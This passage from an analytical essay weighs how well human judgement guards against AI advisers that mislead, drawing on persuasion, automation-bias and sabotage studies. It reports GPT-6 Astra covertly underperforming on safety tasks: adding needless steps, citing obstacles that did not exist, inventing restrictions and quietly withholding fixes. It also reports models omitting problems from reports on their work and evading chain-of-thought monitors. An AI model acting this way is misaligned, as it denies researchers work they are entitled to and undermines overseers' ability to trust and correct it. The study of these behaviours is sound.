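The effects of persuasion fade considerably over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and their earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

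Fading protects opinions more than decisions, because people can act before the effect fades. A participant who later lost interest in Save the Children had still made the first donation. Likewise, if the researcher commits her budget on the afternoon she reads the summary, she will have spent the money even if she no longer finds the summary convincing ten months later. She also keeps coming back with questions, which gives the adviser the chance to influence her again if it needs to.

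Labeling a message as AI-generated may not be enough to protect readers, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A more specific warning seems to help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a model set up to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in views by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

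In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference beyond the general warning. Economic theory suggests it should have helped a great deal, because a reader who knows the adviser's goal can correct for it. The participants may have worked out the model's position within a few messages without being told, a chance that someone reading a quietly selective summary would not have.

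The experiments also don't show whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade, because Orchinik and Rand did not test it with a model that was giving balanced advice. If warned readers discount honest and misleading advice equally, they will act on less good advice as well as less bad advice. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't settle the question.

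Half of the persuasive effect still remained. Suppose the warning leads the researcher to give each finding in her summary half as much weight, so that it takes two favourable findings to double her odds instead of one. Her odds fall from 16:1 to 4:1, which is still a probability of 80%. She needs the four missing findings to get back to 50%, and an adviser with the opposite aim would have a strong reason to mention them.

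## How often do people follow wrong advice they could have checked?

The researcher who trusted the one-sided summary could have found the four missing findings by searching the literature herself. It would have taken a day or two, but she skipped it because the summary looked complete. Officials at the ministry choosing between two training schemes could not have found out in time which scheme was better, however hard they tried, so they needed a new way to check advice.

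One reason people skip checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake it causes. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. The researcher's mistake was closer to an omission, because nothing in the summary prompted her to look for unfavourable findings.

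### Why people don't check

A good track record makes checking a model's advice seem like a waste of time, and often it is. Suppose one in 100 of a model's recommendations is wrong, each recommendation takes ten minutes to check, and a typical error wastes two hours of a researcher's time. She would spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error she caught, so she would save time by checking nothing. But sabotage could waste far more of her time than a typical error. If it wasted six months, or about 1,000 working hours, checking every recommendation would save time on average even if only one in 6,000 were sabotaged, provided the check caught it. She can't tell from a few hundred good recommendations whether sabotage is that rare.

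Time pressure also affects how often people follow wrong advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to check. So they check least when checking takes the most work, which is also when a flaw is most likely to go unnoticed.

Explanations do not reliably help people reject bad advice, and a fluent one can make people feel they have checked the advice when they have not. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Giving the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

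When several people handle the same document, each may assume someone else has checked it. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Much of the best evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists could check every suggestion by looking at the image, as they would in their ordinary work.

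| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares two sets of mammograms, and nobody read either set without suggestions. The radiologists might therefore have rated some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly even without them. But unless those 12 were exceptionally hard, the wrong suggestions account for most of the gap.

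AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a later experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases on their own and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the tool. The errors were the tool's own, so the result does not depend on researchers choosing especially misleading ones.

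The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. The small difference suggests they did not simply stop looking. They may have seen the cancer but assumed it was harmless because the tool had not marked it.

Physicians might be more careful with written advice that they can choose to ignore. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI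 Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six patients, and the errors affected scores only for the three patients they concerned, scores for those three were about 28 points lower. The physicians with flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

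All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not make them immune to wrong advice. The trial also had no group working without AI advice, so it could not compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong recommendations made them less accurate than they were unaided.

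### Novices and experts

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even so, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak spots in blood vessels). Some scans had harmless features that an AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Also out of 30, the number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three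 readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it fits the pattern that experience helps.

Expertise helped much less when security specialists accepted an assistant's insecure code, perhaps because a radiologist may form her own opinion of an image as soon as she sees it, whereas a programmer in a hurry may check only whether the program works. If so, experience protects people mainly when the task makes them use it. People also tend to ask for advice on subjects they know less about, which makes the advice harder for them to check. An eminent biologist, for example, may know too little statistics to check a model's choice of statistical method.

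### When training rewards approval

People would also check less if wrong advice became more convincing. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards answers that look right to people, whether or not they are right.

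Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of RLHF on two tasks, using small models that are now long out of date. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

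The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements from the same task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

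The training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the questions, the models learned to give more consistent arguments for wrong answers, backed by selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, their faulty programs more often passed the simple tests the students wrote.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become lazier. But a passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through only 750 in three minutes. The evaluators could have checked the answers with more time, but under the limit they mostly had to take the advice on trust.

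Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and there is no sign that they withheld better answers, so this is not sabotage, but it matters for detecting sabotage. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that examines a model's internal activity. An earlier team had used the original detector to identify a deliberately compromised model's bad code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). The adapted version did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

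Later work has cast serious doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score mainly by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

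They repeated only the version with the general reward and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less severe fault. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply included there, Wen's team argues that many companies shorten texts in training and that real reviewers have no time to read long sources either. The second point is fair, but a reviewer who has read nothing is an extreme case. The original experiment therefore shows that RLHF can teach a model to mislead reviewers when they lack key information, but it provides little evidence about how much ordinary training does so.

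Other work broadly supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's answers given the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language, including paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that flattery often gets worse after training on human preferences, and suggests that reward models learn to favour agreement because raters do. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on user feedback has led released products to mislead people.

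### References that nobody looked up

Checking whether a cited article exists takes a minute or two and no expertise, but people sometimes don't do it. In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI and then withdrew it. At least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography did not exist, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised consequences for the people who drafted the policy and those responsible for checking its quality.

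At three minutes each, looking up all 67 sources would have taken less than three and a half hours. Looking up 20 at random would have taken an hour and given an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six fakes.

The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar problem with a 526-page report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. According to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*, the report cost C$1.6 million and at least four of its citations did not exist. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the report attributed fake studies to real researchers. Deloitte later corrected the citations and reissued the report.

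There is no sign that a model invented any of these references on purpose. Journalists or campaigners happened to uncover these cases, so they don't show how often such errors get through. Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* which found that, by early 2026, about 57 in every 10,000 biomedical papers contained invented references, 12 times the rate in 2023.

A citation to an article that doesn't exist is about the easiest flaw to find in a report. If a model cites a real article but misdescribes its findings, the reader has to open the article and understand it to notice the error. A reader who hasn't checked that the article exists certainly hasn't done that. Models may also be least reliable where checking takes the most expertise. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented about one in five of its citations,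 and did so more often on specialised topics.

### People also reject good advice

Some people trust machines too little, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion. This may partly explain the results of a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Some physicians may have dismissed correct answers, though others may have asked the model poor questions.

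Readers can also reject a machine's false alarms, and those in the mammography study coped much better with false alarms than with missing warnings. The tool wrongly marked 14 healthy cases as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these when working alone and 39% with the tool, so its false alarms did not make them more likely to see cancer. The tool showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. All the readers had done the unaided reading first, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

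Specialists can also catch many of a language model's mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Reviewers usually caught the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. When they asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself, which a saboteur might not do.

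An AI tool that is usually right can do more good than harm even if automation bias often leads its users to follow it when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The good would not outweigh the harm with a tool that chose its errors to do the most damage.

Some ways of presenting advice seem to improve checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95%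 interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both, the trial cannot show which one helped.

A simpler precaution is for people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Without the tool, the mammography readers found many cancers that they later missed with it. A clinic that kept the first reading and required an explanation for any change would at least notice any disagreement between the reader and the tool. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses first, but notes that no one has demonstrated the effect on patients. This precaution would also do little for the researcher with three experiments, who had no ranking of her own to record.

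People who rarely make independent judgements may lose the ability to do so. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who began routinely using AI in bowel examinations (colonoscopies). When they worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the decline.

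### Errors chosen to be missed

These rates could greatly overstate how often people would catch sabotage, because a saboteur might choose errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose errors come in ten equally common kinds, and a reviewer always catches eight kinds and never catches the other two. She catches 80% of accidental errors, but none of the errors from a saboteur that knows which two kinds she misses and uses only those. A saboteur that chose at random would still fail 80% of the time, so its advantage depends on how well it can predict what she will notice. Training on reviewers' approval could give a model some of that knowledge.

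Researchers planted the errors in several of the medical experiments, generally to learn whether doctors would follow wrong advice. In the Pakistani trial, for example, the errors had to be clinically significant but did not have to be as hard to spot as possible. The human saboteur in the Redwood study did try to avoid detection, and auditors missed most of the flaws even though they were looking for sabotage.

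The experiments also differ from ordinary work in how often the advice is wrong and how much is at stake. Suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and for half of the patients in the Pakistani trial. Errors that common might make a careful participant suspicious, whereas a user whose adviser is almost always right gets no such warning. But a doctor treating a real patient has more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer reading a fictional case, and may check more carefully.

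A saboteur could also undermine some of the aids that help people catch ordinary mistakes. The traffic light depends on three other models detecting the error. If a flaw is too subtle for them to detect, the physician sees a green light and has even less reason to check.

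## Do today's models give sabotaged advice without being told to?

In most of the experiments described so far, a person planted the flaw or told the model to mislead. The researcher with three experiments also needs to know how often an ordinary model would mislead her without being told to.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when instructed, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Suppose a skilled model, when told to ruin an experiment, gets its flaw past the reviewers half the time, but tries this unprompted in only one task in 100,000. A laboratory that gives it 10,000 tasks a year should expect one successful sabotage every 20 years. If a clumsy model gets past the reviewers 5% of the time but tries in one task in 100, the same laboratory should expect five successes a year. A capability test alone would make the skilled model look ten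 times as dangerous, although the clumsy one would succeed 100 times as often.

To measure capability, researchers tell a model to sabotage a task and count how often it succeeds. Benton and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, published an early set of sabotage evaluations in 2024. To measure propensity, researchers have to give the model an ordinary task that offers a chance to do harm, without mentioning that chance. Good behaviour in such a test is hard to interpret. The model may have no inclination to sabotage, may have recognised the test, or may sabotage too rarely to be caught in a limited number of trials.

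### Looking for spontaneous sabotage

In April 2026, Robert Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published a study that tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage. This is good evidence that the models don't sabotage work routinely. But if the scenarios count as independent trials, the result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. A large company may send its models thousands of requests a day, so a rate that low could still produce sabotage every day.

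Kirk and colleagues found some cases in which a model continued sabotage that was already under way. Continuing sabotage is less worrying than starting it, because something else has to introduce the flaw first. It matters mainly for long projects, where an AI agent often takes over files and plans from an earlier session. If those plans include a misleading experiment, the researcher cannot count on the agent to flag it.

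Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found worse behaviour in simulations, where models working as autonomous agents in high-stakes situations covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A transcript label is a kind of advice, since somebody else relies on it to decide what to do. Case studies of invented situations can show that a model is willing to do such things, but not how often it would do them in real use.

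Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a milder problem with advice itself. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse fewer requests, and found slightly more self-serving bias, for instance when the model recommended AI systems to users. The model made somewhat misleading statements as a result. Its bias was still within the very low range of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic saw no clear case of it choosing to sabotage its evaluations or safeguards.

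### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence of a released model doing worse work without being told to comes from OpenAI. On 4 November 2026 it published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's article *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August. Its researchers complained that on safety work Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and blamed technical obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress on a project for days, then moved quickly after switching to another model.

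To rule out the possibility that safety tasks are harder than other research, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the comments, the documentation, and the names of variables and functions, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. It scored the work against a checklist hidden from the model. Astra completed about 16% of the items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

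OpenAI also read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and removed certain runs to see whether those runs explained the gap.

| Runs in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

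Runs in which the model states a decision to withhold help account for only 0.3 points of the gap, so a reviewer who searched the reasoning for such decisions would have missed nearly all of the gap. Runs with some ethical doubt account for most of the rest. Ethical doubt and poor work clearly tend to occur together, though the doubt may not cause the poor work.

OpenAI found the same behaviour in its employees' everyday use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. In one case, a researcher was testing a monitoring system by training a model to evade it. Astra worked out that repairing some code might let the experiment proceed, so it did not offer the repair and did not tell the researcher why. In another, a researcher asked for a dataset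 that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

At a rate of 0.25%, or one request in 400, a team that sent 2,000 safety requests a month would meet about five such decisions. OpenAI regards the figure as a possible lower bound because most of the gap in the coding tasks appeared without any stated decision. A model with this rate would have a 48% chance of showing no such decisions in 297 independent trials, so Kirk and colleagues' clean result for the Claude models does not rule out sabotage at that rate.

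### Why Astra held back

OpenAI's leading explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask models to do things that look harmful out of context, such as writing attacks or training another model to break its rules. Astra may have learned to avoid harmful work and applied the lesson too broadly. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap between the two framings grew by half, which fits this explanation well. OpenAI also searched many reasoning records and found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its own release, or hold back safety research as part of a plan.

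The Codex figures give this explanation some further support. Astra openly refused 1.63% of safety requests and 0.56% of capabilities requests. If open refusals and silent decisions are separate cases, about 13% of Astra's recorded objections to safety work were silent, compared with about 16% for capabilities work. So Astra objected to safety work much more often but did not hide a larger share of its objections. A model that planned to obstruct safety research in particular might be expected to hide a larger share of those objections. However, this calculation covers only the decisions that Astra stated in its reasoning, and OpenAI accepts that Astra could have had motives it did not write down.

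OpenAI also looked for a cause in training, but has not settled on one. The gap was close to zero when Astra's reinforcement learning began and grew to six points by the end. In certain tests, one of the graders used in this stage gave higher scores to work that quietly fell short than to either open refusals or completed work. This could teach a model to hold back without saying so, much as human reviewers can teach one to sound convincing. OpenAI also found that training on one set of examples made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted the effect of that training from the finished model, the gap disappeared. But subtracting an effect this way isn't a normal way to train a model, and further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour.

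Critics were more alarmed. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thought that an aligned model would simply have told the user it didn't want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the institute Karnofsky criticised, since renamed) thought that a surprise of this kind showed that OpenAI did not understand what was going on inside its models. He thought the company should back off from using them to build their successors.

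These readings conflict less than they seem to. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the model was uncomfortable rather than malicious, but agreed that the behaviour was a misalignment. Soares's argument doesn't depend on malice either, because a developer that cannot predict excessive caution may also be unable to predict something worse. The disagreement is about how reassuring a harmless motive should be when nobody intended the behaviour and the company's misalignment monitors did not flag it.

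Some of Astra's behaviour also fits the definition of sabotage used here, whatever its motive. In the monitoring experiment, it was able to supply the repair but withheld it because it would have helped, while appearing to carry on with the task. The rest of the gap is harder to classify, because a model that puts in less effort whenever a task makes it uneasy might never decide to do worse work. "Covert underperformance" is a better name for that behaviour.

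Mowshowitz also quotes a staff member at Soares's institute, who uses the name keltan and found that Astra kept adding subtle mistakes to videos about the dangers of AI, but not to videos for a youth arts charity. This resembles OpenAI's result but is much weaker evidence, because the two kinds of video probably differed in difficulty, and keltan had disliked OpenAI and distrusted Astra from the start.

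### The harm to research

A model that withholds help does the same harm to a research project whether it is uneasy about the task or hostile. In the monitoring experiment, the researcher was training a model to evade the monitor to find out whether the monitor could be beaten. If the training fails because Astra withheld a repair, she may wrongly conclude that the monitor is robust and start relying on it. She would reach the same conclusion if Astra had withheld the repair to keep the monitor weak.

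Covert underperformance also slows safety research relative to the research that makes models more powerful. If progress depended only on the number of items completed, a team would need 1.6 times as many attempts to get as much safety work as capabilities work out of Astra. Real projects aren't that simple, because people notice delays and change tools, as OpenAI's researcher did. That researcher could see that the project was stuck, but the researcher with three experiments gets an answer straight away, and it would look finished even if the model had put little effort into comparing the experiments.

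The motive matters more for the remedy. If Astra is merely too cautious, its failures should cluster around tasks that look dubious, so researchers can anticipate them and use another model for those tasks. OpenAI can also train future models to refuse openly. If a model wanted to obstruct research, its failures would cluster where they did the most damage, and it would have a reason to behave well in any test designed to correct it.

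A model can also mislead people when it reports on its own work. In the documentation for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI stated that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. Such an omission needn't be deliberate, since a model may have learned that graders prefer confident summaries. But it has the same effect as the one-sided literature summary. If a model tells the researcher that an analysis ran successfully but leaves out that a third of the data failed to load, she will trust a result she would otherwise have checked.

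### How Anthropic rates the danger

In its February report, Anthropic assessed the risk that sabotage by its own models would contribute to a catastrophe, and called it "very low but not negligible" overall. It described eight ways this could happen, four of which can happen largely through advice. For each, it rated how much reassurance it drew from the model's apparent lack of motive and how much from monitoring.

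| Route | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sabotage of safety research | Act often, with little skill | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Act rarely, with great skill | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | Act rarely, with great skill | Moderate | Moderate |
| Influence on government decisions | Act often, with moderate skill | Strong | Weak |

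Anthropic relies most on models' lack of motive where it expects monitoring to work worst, as with diffuse sabotage and influence on governments. Both need frequent misbehaviour, which Anthropic thinks would require a consistent aim that testing would probably reveal. If a model misbehaved in 1% of conversations, 1,000 realistic tests would indeed almost certainly include at least one example, but someone would still have to recognise it as sabotage.

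Astra's case shows a gap in this argument. Astra often fell short, mostly in safety research, yet OpenAI found no aim behind this. A search for dangerous goals could miss a model that is merely reluctant to do the work. The February report covers a different company's model, but Anthropic acknowledged a similar weakness. It expected that a model that regularly held back on purpose would eventually reveal this in its written reasoning. But it recognised that when the chance to hold back was obvious and needed no planning, the model might take it without leaving any sign in that reasoning.

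Anthropic also doubted that it could detect the problem by looking for areas of research where a model did unusually badly, because the areas differ so much in difficulty. OpenAI's matched tasks offer a way around this, because the two versions of each task differ only in how they describe the work. Anthropic is somewhat reassured by the fact that it trains its models on coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable results, which rewards them for doing their best on similar tasks. It thinks this carries over to safety research to some extent, but it did not train Opus 4.6 directly on safety tasks.

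The rating for governments is based on less evidence. Anthropic ran what it called a few "very lightweight assessments" and did not expect the model to behave very differently in government work. It can see little of how officials use its models, and could not fully rule out that an adversary had planted a hidden behaviour in one. It was moderately reassured by governments' caution in adopting new technology. That reassurance would weaken if the ministry in the earlier example began to ask a model about every training scheme. Anthropic listed heavy government reliance on any language model for important decisions among the developments that would call its conclusions into question.

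All these ratings concern catastrophes, so they would not change if a model wasted months of one researcher's time or led a ministry to choose the worse of two schemes.

### METR's review

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, in which the company made much the same case. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also thought several of the claims behind that conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments.

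METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't attack computer systems or try to escape, since somebody would probably notice. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't give bad advice, because bad advice seldom causes an incident that anyone could report.

METR was harsher about another part of the February report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Automated research is a different danger from sabotage, but Anthropic's case on sabotage rested partly on people still taking part in every critical stage of its research, so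 Anthropic needs to know how quickly that is changing.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report also covered models newer than Opus 4.6, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

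Anthropic's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of those arguments, not because it had discovered sabotage. Its tests are one reason for doubt. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in an assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

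The rating also rose even though the definition of sabotage had narrowed. In February Anthropic counted accidental damage to safety research as sabotage, but the August analysis excluded honest mistakes and careless code. The increase may therefore understate how much Anthropic's confidence had fallen.

Anthropic's central claim in August was that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without leaving signs of it. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but objected that much of the evidence came from evaluations, and a model able to act covertly might also recognise an evaluation and behave differently.

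He also doubted that Anthropic would notice the signs. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It may have watched these test runs less closely than its employees' daily work, but an attack on a website is much easier to notice than a poor choice of experiment.

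On diffuse sabotage, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the company would probably catch a model that consciously held back, at least over time. He was less sure about a model that did poor work because it lacked motivation. He thought this already happened to some extent, but not yet enough to be a serious problem by itself. OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest that the effect can be large enough on some safety tasks to matter to the researchers.

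### When the reasoning is harder to read

Both companies' evidence about models' motives depends heavily on reading what the models write before they answer. OpenAI used this to conclude that Astra had no plan, and Anthropic used it to argue that persistent sabotage would be detected. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on how well the model can reason without writing down its reasoning and how well it can keep a secret.

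Written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors in adversarial tests. Most of those tests told the model to evade the monitor, so they measured capability. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. So a model can become better behaved on average while its remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

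Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues and the public in September that he was deeply worried by the trend. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quotes him as calling readable reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". OpenAI can conclude less than it could a year earlier from the absence of a plan in a model's reasoning.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be under evaluation, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested Astra before its release, thought that this greatly reduced what it could learn from the results. The problem is worst for studies that look for spontaneous sabotage, because finding none is weak evidence if the model knew it was being watched.

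Matched tasks depend less on readable reasoning, because they measure how much work a model does and can reveal a gap in effort between two versions of a task even if the model never mentions it. They revealed such a gap in Astra, even though Astra often recognises tests. Finding no gap would be less informative, because a model that recognised the comparison could work equally hard on both versions.

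## When does a human in between add little protection, and what restores it?

If tests cannot rule out that a model would mislead the researcher, protection has to come from her being the one who acts on its advice. This gives some protection even if she never spots a flaw. A model with access to a laboratory's computers could change a thousand files before anyone looked, while a model that only gives advice has to wait for her to read its suggestion, agree with it and carry it out. She also knows what she did and why, so she can review it later.

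The protection that the recipient's judgement adds depends on the decision and on how she works. The table lists seven conditions that weaken this protection and compares the adviser with the same model acting alone.

| Condition | Why her judgement adds little | What she still prevents, compared with a model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome comes late or never | She cannot learn from results which advice was bad | A long run of actions before anyone has looked at the first |
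| Nobody can undo the decision | Noticing the flaw afterwards does not help | Action at a moment that the model chooses |
| A few flaws are enough | Nearly everything she reads is sound, and one miss may decide the matter | Flaws in places where nobody asked for advice |
| Honest errors are common | She corrects the flaw and thinks no more of it | Changes that leave no written proposal to go back to |
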